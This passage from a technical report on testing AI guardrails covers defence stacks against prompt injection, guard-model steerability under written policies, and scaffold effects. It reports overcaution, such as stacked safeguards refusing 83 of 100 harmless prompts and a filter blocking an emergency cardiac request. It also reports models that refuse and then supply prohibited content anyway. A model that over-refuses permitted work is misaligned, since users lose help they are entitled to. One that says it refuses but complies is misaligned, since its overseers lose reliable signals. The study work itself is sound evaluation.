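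A tester who changed only the filter would probably have missed it. With none of the four passages, both modes let through 90% of jailbreaks, and strict let through fewer malware requests than mild (38% compared with 44%). Abdulkadir cites the drop in malware success from 48% with no filter to 38% with the strict one as evidence that filtering helps. But in ten of the other 14 sets, strict let through more malware requests than mild. The model wrote new answers for every configuration, so the result without the passages was probably due to chance.

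The jailbreak percentages are doubtful because the same classifier both filtered the answers and judged the results. In mild mode, the filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or higher with a standard refusal, yet the classifier still judged about 90% of the final exchanges harmful. Unless the judging threshold was below 0.5, the classifier must have flagged many of the refusals, presumably because it also read the jailbreak prompt. The true share of harmful answers could be far lower.

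The grid also shows how easily chance can look like an interaction. For the harmless prompts, the study measured how often the classifier called the final response harmful. With none of the four passages, the mild filter reduced this rate from 42% to 22%, or 20 percentage points. With both jailbreak passages, it reduced the rate from 32% to 30%, or 2 points. This 18-point difference makes the filter look almost redundant when the passages are present.

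But each rate comes from only 50 prompts. If the results are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.42 × 0.58 + 0.22 × 0.78 + 0.32 × 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 50] ≈ 0.13.

The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.43, so the data are compatible with both no interaction and a very large one. A tester would need about 200 prompts per configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.18. Comparing results prompt by prompt might reduce that number if every configuration received the same prompts.

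The rest of the grid suggests that most of the apparent interaction was chance. Averaged over the four combinations of malware passages, the mild filter's reduction was 0.185 without the jailbreak passages and 0.13 with both, so the difference shrinks to 0.055, with a standard error of about 0.06. An automated search in the same study began with only ten prompts per dataset, which gives a single rate a standard error of up to 0.16. Ten prompts may be enough to discard terrible configurations, but not to distinguish between most of the others.

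### When defences get in each other's way

Larger interactions appear when several defences read or rewrite the same text. In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 13 defences against hostile instructions hidden in emails or files that an agent may read. They arranged the defences in 65 ordered stacks of one to four, plus an undefended baseline. With each stack, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted 40 ordinary tasks containing no attack.

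The table shows results for three of these defences. TaskShield checks each action the agent proposes, PromptArmor neutralises suspicious text returned by tools, and CommandSans removes text that looks like a command.

| Defences | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| TaskShield | 57.5% |
| PromptArmor | 72.5% |
| CommandSans | 72.5% |
| PromptArmor and TaskShield | 62.5% |
| PromptArmor and CommandSans | 70% |
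| TaskShield and CommandSans | 50% |
| All three | 22.5% |

A tester who saw only the results for the pairs would not expect 22.5%. With 40 tasks, each task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so chance could explain part of the drop. But the researchers also ran each stack 240 times with hostile instructions planted in the data, and measured how often the agent still finished the user's task. It finished between 46% and 57% of the time with the three pairs and 7% of the time with the full trio, which is strong evidence of a three-way interaction.

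One two-way failure depended on the order in which two defences, Spotlighting and CommandSans, ran. Spotlighting marks untrusted text by adding an eight-character tag to words. CommandSans removes commands from text but ignores any text shorter than eight characters. In one task, the agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. Spotlighting's tags made the title long enough for CommandSans to examine, CommandSans removed "Help" as a command, and the agent wrote only "me". Running CommandSans first solved the problem. An ordinary covering array would list both defences as "on" and never vary their order, so a tester has to include the order as a separate setting.

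A third defence can also hide a fault in a pair. With Spotlighting and CommandSans together, the agent completed only 20% of the tasks. When the researchers placed PromptArmor between them, completion rose to 52.5%. A covering array guarantees that every pair appears in some configuration, but if this pair appeared only in configurations that also had PromptArmor, the tester would see a much milder problem.

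With Spotlighting, PromptArmor, TaskShield and CommandSans stacked, the system completed two of the 40 tasks. Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the 38 failures to interactions, six to a single defence and two to unclear causes. With Qwen-Max or DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the main model, the system completed about half the tasks under the same four defences, so the choice of main model is also one of the interacting settings.

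The researchers wrote the code that connected these defences, so a vendor's integrated product might do better. Recording where each piece of cleaned text came from alone raised the four-defence stack from 5% to 35%. Still, an operator who combines defences from several suppliers has to write similar code and could make similar mistakes.

Stacked safeguards can also refuse harmless requests that none of them would refuse alone. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old, small chat model, and sent it 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, the system refused between 8 and 39 of the prompts, and 60 different prompts were refused in at least one of the seven tests. With all seven safeguards on, it refused 83, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard.

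The extra refusals arose because two of the safeguards change what the model receives, rather than only allowing or blocking a message. One adds an instruction that encourages refusal, and the other sends the model several altered copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone, and they changed what the remaining safeguards checked. No commercial service could tolerate a refusal rate of 83%, so the exact figure is a poor guide to ordinary products. But the result shows that adding up false positives from separate tests can underestimate the total, even when the tester counts each prompt only once.

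Some interactions cause obvious failures. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), the researchers wrapped four defences for an agent's memory around one another, and a component that ranks stored memories lost access to them and failed on every question. They fixed the bug before the reported runs, but noted that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result. A tester can reduce that risk by including a few questions that the system can answer only if the component works.

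### Side effects on other risks

A change meant to reduce one kind of harm can increase another. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, measured this in 32 models altered to improve safety, fairness or privacy. The researchers made 18 of the models by applying six defences to three base models, and took the other 14 from earlier work. They compared each model with its original version on risks that the defence was not meant to affect, such as agreement with stereotypes or leakage of personal data.

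Of the 166 comparisons, 128 (77.1%) showed a statistically significant change, mostly for the worse. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results at the usual 5% level. Some problems appeared only under stronger tests, such as attempts to extract training data, and not in response to direct questions. In four selected cases, the researchers gave the original model a similar amount of harmless training instead. This did not reproduce the increase in risk, so the defences themselves were probably responsible.

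An overlapping team then studied what happens when a developer applies two defences in succession (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Defenses at Odds*). They tested 144 ordered pairs across six models with one to eight billion parameters. In 57 cases, the second defence reduced its target risk but weakened the first one's protection. In all 12 cases where a form of safety training called CAT followed a fairness defence, it undid between 19% and 72% of the fairness improvement.

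The effects of other combinations depended on the model. A privacy defence applied after safety training reversed 70% of the safety improvement on the smaller Gemma model, but improved safety further on the larger one. The researchers trained each combination only once and counted any worsening as a conflict, including one pair in which the second defence reversed only 0.2% of the first one's gain. The count of 57 therefore probably includes some chance variation, and it doesn't show how often such conflicts occur in general.

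In both studies, the defences changed the model itself, so an operator can't switch them on and off like a filter. The results matter most when a provider announces that a new version is better in one respect. If the provider says the model now protects privacy better, for example, the operator should also rerun the tests for hate speech and violence.

### The application around the model

Developers often build applications around a model using code, called a scaffold, that calls the model several times for each request. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested how scaffolds affect safety scores. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, answered questions directly and through three scaffolds, giving 60,112 scored results. The questions came from four benchmarks on bias, truthfulness, flattery of the user's opinions, and appropriate refusal. Gringras registered the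 main hypotheses and methods in advance, though some details changed later.

The pooled safety score was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with a scaffold that lets the model reason and use simple tools, and 75.0% with a scaffold in which a second call criticises the first answer. The score was 68.6% with a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a question into parts, answers them separately and combines the answers.

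The average hides large differences between models. Map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's overall score by 15.5 percentage points but raised Llama 4's by 0.9. On the questions about flattery, Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8. An operator who tested the scaffold with one model and then switched to the other could therefore be wrong even about whether the scaffold raises or lowers scores.

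Much of the loss seems to come from map-reduce, which usually dropped the answer options when it split up a multiple-choice question. Most of the test was multiple choice. Restoring the options on 200 truthfulness and bias questions recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none for Llama 4. The drop from 75.9% to 68.6% therefore doesn't mean the models became that much more willing to cause harm. But a scaffold that drops answer options might also drop an exception from a written policy, so an operator should test the complete application with the policy it will use.

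### How far the few-settings rule carries over

The main objection to using covering arrays on AI systems is that nobody has shown that these systems' failures usually involve only a few settings. In ordinary software, a fault often lies in code that runs only when a few conditions hold. A language model processes its instructions and the whole conversation together, so there is no obvious reason why its failures should depend on only two or three settings. Even a written policy that the tester treats as one setting may contain rules that depend on one another.

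Tests of image and text classifiers offer some encouraging evidence that the effects of combined changes can be predicted from tests of fewer changes. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) distorted the classifiers' inputs in several ways, such as blurring a picture and changing its brightness. They trained a model on results for one or two distortions and used it to predict accuracy under three or four, with an overall error of less than 7%. That average could conceal larger errors for particular combinations. More importantly, blurring a photograph differs from changing a policy or filter, so the finding may not carry over to safety settings.

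Testers already combine features to write safety prompts. *ASTRAL* (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that combines 14 categories of harm with six writing styles and five persuasion techniques. There are 420 possible combinations, but 84 are enough to include every pair. This reduction doesn't establish how many features must combine to cause a typical failure, and all the features belong to the prompt rather than the system's configuration.

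The closest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who tested 20 trios of defences and all the pairs within them. With most trios, the agent's task completion rate was no more than 12.5 percentage points below its rate with the worst of the three pairs. The trio of TaskShield, PromptArmor and CommandSans was a clear exception. With another trio, the agent completed 50% of the tasks, compared with 75% to 82.5% for the pairs within it. This somewhat resembles the pattern in software, where testing pairs reveals most problems and testing triples reveals some more. But the researchers tested only a few of the possible combinations, and they measured completed tasks, not policy violations.

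The objection is stronger for the model's own judgement than for the software around it. Ordinary code handles streaming, timeouts and the order in which two text cleaners run, so the few-settings rule probably applies to them. Testing each configuration with a few prompts that clearly violate the policy may be enough to find most of these faults. Detecting changes in how often a model misjudges borderline cases takes hundreds of prompts, and no covering array can reduce that number.

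An operator with only one live configuration should test that exact configuration first, whatever the right value of t is. Covering arrays are more useful to a platform whose customers choose their own settings, or to an operator who changes settings often. The clinic chain could send a plainly prohibited question through each configuration in a pairwise array, with streaming as one of the settings. If it suspected that new instructions had weakened its filter, it could send about 200 prompts to each of the four combinations of old or new instructions with the filter on or off.

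## Whether models apply the policy they are given or the one they were trained on

Before an operator gives a guard model a written policy, the developer has already trained it to recognize unsafe text from many harmful and harmless examples. When the policy agrees with that training, a correct verdict doesn't show which of the two produced it. The difference matters when the policy departs from the training. A sexual health charity may want to allow explicit questions, and a school may want to block any mention of alcohol. If the guard model falls back on its training in such cases, editing the policy will change very little.

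### Measuring steerability

Steerability is how far a model's verdicts change, in the right direction, when the written policy changes. The simplest measure is the flip rate. Let *f*(*x* | *s*) be the model's verdict on message *x* under policy *s*. For *N* messages and two policies, *s* and *s*′,

flip rate = (number of messages for which *f*(*x* | *s*′) ≠ *f*(*x* | *s*)) / *N*.

The flip rate means little until the tester compares it with the share of messages whose correct verdict changes. Suppose the charity's new policy should reverse the verdict on 15 of 100 messages. A guard model that reverses only five is following the old policy too closely. One that reverses 15 may be even worse. If only five of those reversals are correct, it now has 20 verdicts wrong: the ten it failed to reverse and the ten it reversed by mistake. Assuming it was right about all 100 messages under the old policy,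 its accuracy is now 80%, lower than the 85% it would have scored by ignoring the new policy.

Accuracy under the new policy can also mislead. If a guard model wrongly blocks a message under the old policy and the operator then adds a rule against that message, the same decision becomes correct. The safest test gives credit only when the model judges the message correctly under both policies.

### Thirteen judges and an altered policy

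*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere and the University of Oxford, measured steerability in 13 models released between 2024 and March 2026. Ten were general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other three were guard models: Llama Guard 4, Nemotron Safety Guard and the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard. The paper calls all 13 "judges".

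Their main test used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean. Human annotators noted whether each prompt touched on misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, or violence and hate. They also marked its severity as low (neutral information) or high. The researchers could use these labels to work out the correct verdict under any policy written in terms of the same topics and severity levels.

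The base policy treated only high-severity content as unsafe. One variant treated everything about self-harm as safe and everything about sex as unsafe. A stricter variant treated any mention of the five topics as unsafe, so even "Where can I find resources on self-harm?" became a violation.

The researchers also ran the judges with no policy, and average accuracy stayed within two percentage points of the result with the base policy. The small difference is harmless in itself, since the base policy resembles the ones that AI companies train their models on, but it means a high score on an ordinary safety benchmark is no evidence that a judge uses the policy it is given. An operator can run the same control by deleting the policy from the prompt and counting how many verdicts change.

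Under the two variants, the judges changed about 5% of their verdicts on average when they should have changed more than 15%, and their accuracy fell by up to 15 points. Average accuracy fell, which suggests that the judges did not change too few verdicts simply because they already blocked neutral questions about self-harm. A judge that already did so would have had less to change under the stricter variant, but its accuracy should have risen under that variant.

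Alloula and colleagues then removed every mention of safety from the prompt and asked the judges to sort the same messages into categories "1" and "2". Steerability more than doubled, though it still fell short of what the policies required. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 50%.

| What the judge assessed | Policy | "Safe" or "unsafe" | "1" or "2" |
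|---|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 57.5% | 68.1% |
| User's prompt | Any mention unsafe | 54.1% | 55.9% |
| Chatbot's reply | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Chatbot's reply | Any mention unsafe | 68.4% | 49.4% |

Across all the datasets, the new labels raised accuracy in eight of ten comparisons. In the worst case, they lowered it from 68.4% to the level of guessing, a drop that an operator who only counted flips could have missed.

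Part of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions. For each topic, the numbered prompt listed what belonged in category 1 and in category 2. The safety prompt described low and high severity, and the judge had to combine those descriptions with a general rule. The two prompts gave similar accuracy under the base policy, but this doesn't show that they were equally clear, because the judges did just as well there with no policy.

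### The case for trained priors

Alloula and colleagues explain their results by dividing a judgement into two steps. The judge first identifies what a message is about and how severe it is, then turns that into a verdict. Safety training gives the judge a strong expectation, or prior, about the verdict for each kind of content. The written policy is evidence that can shift this prior, but only to a limited extent.

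Suppose training has left a judge with odds of 99 to 1 that a sexually explicit message counts as "unsafe", and the operator's policy is 10-to-1 evidence that it is safe. By Bayes' rule, the combined odds are still about 10 to 1 for "unsafe". But if the judge has no expectation about whether such a message belongs in category 1 or 2, equally strong evidence from the policy gives odds of 10 to 1 for the category it specifies.

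The researchers didn't measure these priors directly, but a separate test fits the explanation. They gave the judges English prompts containing slang and events from after July 2024, which most of the models had probably never seen. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06. The judges could therefore use new information in the prompt when they had no strong expectation about it.

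As a control, the researchers wrote an absurd policy under which only mentions of ball sports were unsafe. Most judges could follow it, scoring above 95% on 240 texts about ball sports, other sports and unrelated subjects. Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse, perhaps because their developers had trained them heavily on one task.

The researchers then applied the ball-sports policy to the original prompts, many of them harmful. None mentioned sports, so "safe" was always the right answer, and most judges gave it. The Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small Cohere model, got 15% to 45% of the prompts wrong.

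The explanation based on priors does not easily explain why most judges stopped treating violent hatred as "unsafe" under a policy about ball sports but resisted a change to two familiar topics. Perhaps a completely different policy makes it obvious that the usual standards don't apply, while a mostly conventional one leads the model to fill in the rest from training. The study didn't test this, but if it is right, operators should worry most about an unusual exception in an otherwise ordinary policy.

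Steerability also varied by judge, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Judges that adapted well to one variant tended to adapt well to the other. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so an operator can't use an accuracy ranking to choose a steerable guard model.

The main evidence that models apply the policy they are given comes from Weng and colleagues, whose small 2026-era judges changed 32% to 71% of their verdicts when a lenient policy replaced a strict one. This result differs from the contrary evidence partly because Weng and colleagues deliberately drew half of their ASSEBench sample from the roughly 10% of records with different strict and lenient labels. If the 200 records in the strict-to-lenient test had the same mix, the correct verdict changed for roughly half of them, and the judges' flip rates were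 about right.

The studies also used different policies. Weng and colleagues moved from prohibiting "any violation" to prohibiting "clear and significant violations", and both standards may well have appeared in a model's training data. A policy that treats a question about self-harm support as a violation is much less likely to have appeared there. The studies suggest that models use the policy they are given, but follow it less reliably the more it differs from what they learned in training.

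### The same image under opposite policies

Images allow a cleaner test because the tester can keep the image the same and change only the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 2,000 cases from 265 images. Almost every image appears under both a policy that permits it and one that blocks it. For example, a medical education policy permits nudity in a medical context, while a family policy blocks it everywhere. Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each kind of risk.

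To get the labels, three models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon. Ordinary code then applied the policy to the majority answers, so the correct verdict for an image changes only when the policy's logic changes.

The Policy Shift Score uses every pair of cases that share an image and a risk category but have opposite correct verdicts. A model earns credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict twice and scores zero, and one that guesses at random would score about 25.

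| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner, a guard model for images, had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never got both halves of a pair right. It probably recognised risky images without checking whether the policy allowed them. Human testers were 88% to 90% accurate. If their mistakes were independent, they would get both halves right about 79% of the time, so the task is hard but feasible.

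The researchers built their own model, PolicyShiftGuard-7B, from a general model that scored 4.8. They trained it on matched pairs and penalized it unless the blocking policy produced a clearly higher "unsafe" score than the permitting one. Training on the same examples without this penalty lowered the average F1 from 76.9 to 59.2. The model therefore seems to have learned from the contrast between the two policies, not just from training on more policies.

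On policy definitions it hadn't seen in training, the trained model's Policy Shift Score was still 70.4, but its overall accuracy was 69.9%, below Gemini's 78.3%. An operator with an unusual policy might therefore do better with a large general model, even though the general model scores lower on matched pairs.

### When the policy is long and has exceptions

A model may accept the operator's standards and still misapply them because the policy is complicated. *SafePyramid* tests this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies. The model has to list every rule the chatbot broke and no others. The chatbot breaks about six rules in a typical case.

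At the easiest level, the model can judge each rule separately. One rule requires the chatbot to say that its guidance on using a person's social media posts is not legal advice. The next level adds exceptions, which can waive a rule, and conditions, which can make it stricter. If the user mentions research and asks about location data, for instance, the policy also requires written consent. The hardest level rewrites the policy in a fictional vocabulary that the policy defines, so the model can't rely on familiar safety categories.

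The table gives the share of cases in which a model's list was exactly right.

| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

As in OpenAI's test with several policies in one prompt, these scores understate accuracy on individual rules. If errors are independent, a model that judges each rule correctly with probability *p* gets all *K* rules right with probability *p*<sup>*K*</sup>. The policies average about 16, 29 and 33 rules at the three levels. For GPT-5.5, the implied accuracy per rule is

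0.540<sup>1/16</sup> ≈ 96%, 0.353<sup>1/29</sup> ≈ 96% and 0.129<sup>1/33</sup> ≈ 94%.

Longer policies could account for much of GPT-5.5's drop between the first two levels. If its accuracy on each rule had stayed the same as at the easiest level, it would have gotten about 33% of the 29-rule policies exactly right, close to the 35.3% it achieved.

GPT-5.5's rule disagreement rate rises across the three difficulty levels, from 10.3% to 15.3% to 30.8%. This rate is the number of wrong decisions divided by the number of rules that were either broken or reported as broken. It leaves out the rules that the model correctly ignored, so it also tends to rise as a policy gets longer. The rates work out to roughly 0.6, 1.0 and 2.5 mistakes per policy, or errors on nearly 4% of all rules at the first two levels and 6% to 9% at the hardest. The average may still hide trouble with exceptions, since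 most of the added rules are not broken and some are probably easy to dismiss. Exceptions were the largest source of errors for most models at the middle level.

The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard-120b handles short lists of rules fairly well but becomes much less accurate when the rules depend on one another. Policy length can't explain the guard models' sharp drop in accuracy. Based on its accuracy on separate rules, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b should have got about 18% of the 29-rule policies exactly right, but it got only 2%.

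The researchers examined individual mistakes to find their causes. When the rules were separate, GPT-5.5 sometimes reacted to a phrase without noticing that the chatbot was rejecting it or attributing it to someone else. When the rules had exceptions, a common mistake was to apply an exception because a single phrase seemed to match, even though the rest of the conversation ruled it out. When the rules used the fictional vocabulary, GPT-5.5 sometimes reported the condition itself as broken instead of using it to judge another rule.

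Removing familiar safety language does not always help. Alloula and colleagues replaced only the names of the verdicts and left "self-harm" and "violence" in place. At its hardest level, *SafePyramid* replaced the concepts too, and accuracy fell. Training can help a model understand a policy even when it makes the model less likely to accept an unusual verdict.

Three models voted on each label, and experts agreed with over 90% of the sample they reviewed. If 1% of the rule labels were wrong at random, about 28% of the 33-rule policies would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect model would fail those cases. The benchmark has no human score for comparison. It also excludes cases in which a model refused to answer, which GPT-5.5 did 7.9% of the time, although a guard model that refuses to give a verdict is of no use to an operator.

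### Judging one rule at a time

Breaking the policy into separate questions helped the guard models considerably. When *SafePyramid* tested gpt-oss-safeguard-120b on one rule at a time, its exact-match score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on policies with exceptions and from 0.2% to 8.0% on policies written in fictional vocabulary. GPT-5.5's score rose from 35.3% to 51.5% on policies with exceptions but fell from 54.0% to 47.8% on policies made up of separate rules.

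These gains come partly from asking shorter questions and partly from the benchmark gathering the relevant parts of the policy for each question, so the guard model did not have to work out which exceptions belonged to which rule. An operator would have to do that work in advance and keep it up to date. Checking a 29-rule policy this way also takes 29 calls to the model instead of one.

*Policy Compliance of User Requests in Natural Language for AI Systems* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2026) found the opposite effect with simpler questions. The study tested six downloadable models on 225 requests to a technology company's AI system, using nine policies on matters such as passwords and executable code. With all nine policies in one prompt, gpt-oss-120b identified the correct outcome for 55.1% of the requests. When it was asked about one policy at a time, it did so for only 27.6%.

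False alarms explain part of the drop. The model answers nine separate questions about each request, so even a false-positive rate of 9% per question would lead it to flag more than half of acceptable requests. When a request did break a policy, the model often named a wrong policy or added extra ones. It may have detected a problem and attributed it to whichever policy the question was about.

Even 55.1% is a poor result, because a filter that approved every request would have scored 52.9%. The wording of the question strongly affected small models' results. Llama 3.1 8B flagged every request when asked directly about each policy. Its accuracy rose from zero to 53.3% when it first listed the steps needed to fulfil the request and then decided whether those steps involved the forbidden action. This is still barely better than approving everything, so an operator should check how often the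 method wrongly flags requests and how often it wrongly approves them before adopting it.

Another option is to run the model inside a program that lets it plan a task, use tools and check its results. *SafePyramid* tested some models this way, using Claude Code and Codex. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Code raised Claude Opus 4.7's exact-match score from 33.3% to 41.1% on policies with exceptions, but by at most one point at the other two levels. More reasoning also helped GPT-5.5 on the complicated policies but made little difference on separate rules. These methods are probably too slow to check every message in a live chat, but an operator could use them to review a sample.

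### When the main model has to follow the rules

Operators also put rules in the instructions of the main model, which is usually trained to be helpful. A request to compare two car makers is harmless by ordinary standards, so training makes the model inclined to answer it even if the operator's policy prohibits an answer. This may be why the 2025 models that Choi and colleagues tested handled so few prohibited requests correctly.

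When prohibited requests were disguised, more than 60% of the failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 began with a refusal and then supplied the prohibited content anyway. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B usually answered without refusing first. A tester who searched replies for phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have counted many of the GPT-5 and Claude failures as successes.

Stronger wording, which told the models to refuse immediately, changed their scores on plainly prohibited requests by about two points at most and sometimes lowered them. Adding eight worked examples helped more, raising Claude's score on disguised requests from 20% to 34%, but it also lowered Claude's score on permitted requests that looked suspicious from 93% to 87%.

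A separate filter had a much larger effect. Choi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, to screen each request against the policy. The systems then correctly handled about 97% of plainly prohibited requests and 54% to 61% of disguised ones. But they correctly handled only 35% to 38% of permitted requests that looked suspicious, down from 80% to 97% without the filter. One such request asked for the number of an emergency cardiac unit because a colleague had collapsed, which a clinic's chatbot should answer.

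Training was more promising. The researchers trained a model on seven of their eight simulated organisations and tested it on the eighth, a telecom company. Its score on disguised prohibited requests rose from 0% to about 60%, while its handling of permitted requests changed little. The model had apparently learned something general about following an organisation's rules.

These experiments didn't include a run without the policy, so they don't show how much the rules changed the models' behaviour. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with 200 real security incidents at a financial institution. Two models proposed a response to each incident by choosing from five actions, such as collecting evidence or restoring a computer. Each model did this once with the institution's rules in the prompt and once without them.

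Adding the rules reduced GPT-5.2's share of rule-breaking plans from 54% to 47%, but raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 36% to 87%. Three repetitions of the experiment gave similar totals, so random variation is unlikely to explain the changes.

All 466 violations involved two rules that required approval before restoring a computer or disconnecting it from the network, and 431 of them concerned restoring. The models could return only a list of actions, so they could not make restoring a computer conditional on approval. The rules also mentioned restoring by name, which may have prompted Claude to include it. Claude may have meant these plans as suggestions for an analyst to approve, but the test counted them as violations.

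Barbieri and colleagues also checked the plans with ordinary code, which removed all 466 unapproved actions and none of the actions that the human analysts had taken. An operator has little reason to rely on a language model to enforce a rule this precise.

Many rules for agents are less precise, and a trained guard model may suit them better. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had the policy in their instructions with a system that added a guard model trained on examples of permitted and prohibited tool calls. The guard model reduced the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and rejected fewer legitimate requests. This reduction is relative, so if half of all attacks succeeded without the guard model, more than a quarter would still succeed with it. The researchers, from AWS, tested it on scenarios that they had kept out of training but built with the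 same method as the training scenarios. An operator's own policies might differ more from the training data.

### The same policy in two languages

A steerable model should also give the same verdict when a policy's wording changes but its meaning doesn't. Translation is a demanding test because it changes every word. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Pakzad and Nissani wrote English and Farsi versions of a policy for chatbots that advise asylum seekers. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered 30 questions in each language, and three guard models judged every answer under both versions of the policy.

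Two of the guard models scored answers on a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a discrepancy when the two versions led to scores at least two points apart. Glider's scores differed by this much for 36% to 53% of the answers, depending on which chatbot had written them, and FlowJudge's for at most 3.3%. GPT-5-nano, which gave only a pass or a fail, changed its verdict in 10% to 21% of cases.

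FlowJudge gave high scores to nearly everything, including some answers that a human reader rated much lower. Its scores therefore had little room to vary, which makes their consistency less impressive. Glider's figures may include some random variation because the researchers ran it only once. The GPT-5-nano figures are averages of three runs, which still contain some random variation. Rerunning the English policy would show how large this variation is.

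The written explanations suggest that some of the differences were real. With the Farsi policy, Glider criticised one answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and a guard model assumed that a user was Syrian although the question mentioned no nationality. In most comparisons, Glider's scores were closer to the human reader's under the English policy. If a guard model is less accurate with a translated policy, the operator can keep the policy in English and use it to judge messages in other languages.

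### Whether newer models and training close the gap

Weng and colleagues offer some support for the usual reply to these results, which is that models are improving quickly. When they repeated their test with GPT-5.6-sol, a much larger model than their original four, rewording the policy without changing its meaning caused no more flips than rerunning the same prompt. This is evidence that the model is stable, but it doesn't show that the model is steerable.

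A newer version of a model isn't always much better at applying complicated policies. On the 900-case sample from *SafePyramid*, GPT-5.4's average exact-match score was 1.5 points below Claude Opus 4.7's. On the full benchmark, GPT-5.5 was level with Opus 4.7, so the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 seems to have raised the score by only a point or two. Models of similar age can also differ widely, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did on matched images.

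Specialised training produces larger gains, but mostly on policies like those in the training data. *AdaGuard* describes guard models trained on pairs of examples that differ in either the policy or the agent's behaviour, with policies of up to 100 rules. On the researchers' own test, the four-billion-parameter version was right 89.3% of the time, compared with 59.0% for the guard model it was built from. On DynaBench, the test that accompanies DynaGuard, accuracy rose from 51.6% to 71.8%.

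Part of what the model learned therefore carried over to someone else's policies. But DynaGuard-8B scored 80.1% on DynaBench and only 64.1% on AdaGuard's test, so each guard model did best on the test its own developers had built. *UniGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a much smaller model. Adding training examples based on one benchmark's policies raised the model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but barely changed its scores on two others.

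None of these experiments tested the strongest models available in late 2026. The newest models they name are GPT-5.6-sol, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the newest in the study of 13 judges are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Current models may be considerably more steerable. An operator can check this by running about 200 labelled messages through a model three times, with the old policy, the new policy and no policy. Half of the messages should be ones whose correct verdict changes under the new policy.

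## Numbers and words compared on the same task

Experiments with thresholds and experiments with written policies have mostly used different messages and models, so their results are hard to compare. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison. It introduces FlexBench, a benchmark in which the correct verdict on a message depends on how strict the operator wants to be. Some models were steered with a written rubric and others with a threshold, and all were given the same cases.

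### The same cases at three levels of strictness

FlexBench contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot replies from public safety benchmarks. A language model proposed a severity tier for each one, and human annotators checked and corrected it. The tier determines the correct verdict under strict, moderate and loose rules.

| Tier | Typical prompt | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
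| Benign | No risk, or an abstract discussion | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Low | A mild mention or an emotional outburst | Block | Allow | Allow |
| Moderate | A probing question with vague intent | Block | Block | Allow |
| High | A request for specific steps | Block | Block | Block |
| Extreme | A request for a complete guide | Block | Block | Block |

GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and ByteDance's Doubao-1.8 received a written rubric for each rule and answered "safe" or "unsafe". Downloadable guard models such as Qwen3Guard and WildGuard produced a softmax score instead. The researchers chose a separate score threshold for each rule, using cases that were not in the test.

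The team, from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and ByteDance, also trained its own guard model, FlexGuard, to score severity from 0 to 100. Most public training data labels messages only as safe or unsafe, so the researchers had another model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, score each message with a rubric that gives every tier a 20-point band. Because some of these scores contradicted the original labels, the researchers rescaled the scores of safe messages to between 0 and 40 and those of unsafe messages to between 40 and 100. An unsafe message with a score of 10, for example, moved to 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 46.

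FlexGuard first learned to imitate the written reasoning and the scores. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for naming the right harm category and scoring close to the target. If the target is 70, a score of 70 earns 2 points, a score of 35 earns nothing, and a score of 0 loses 2 points. An operator can use the rubric's boundaries (20, 40 and 60) as thresholds or tune the threshold on labelled examples.

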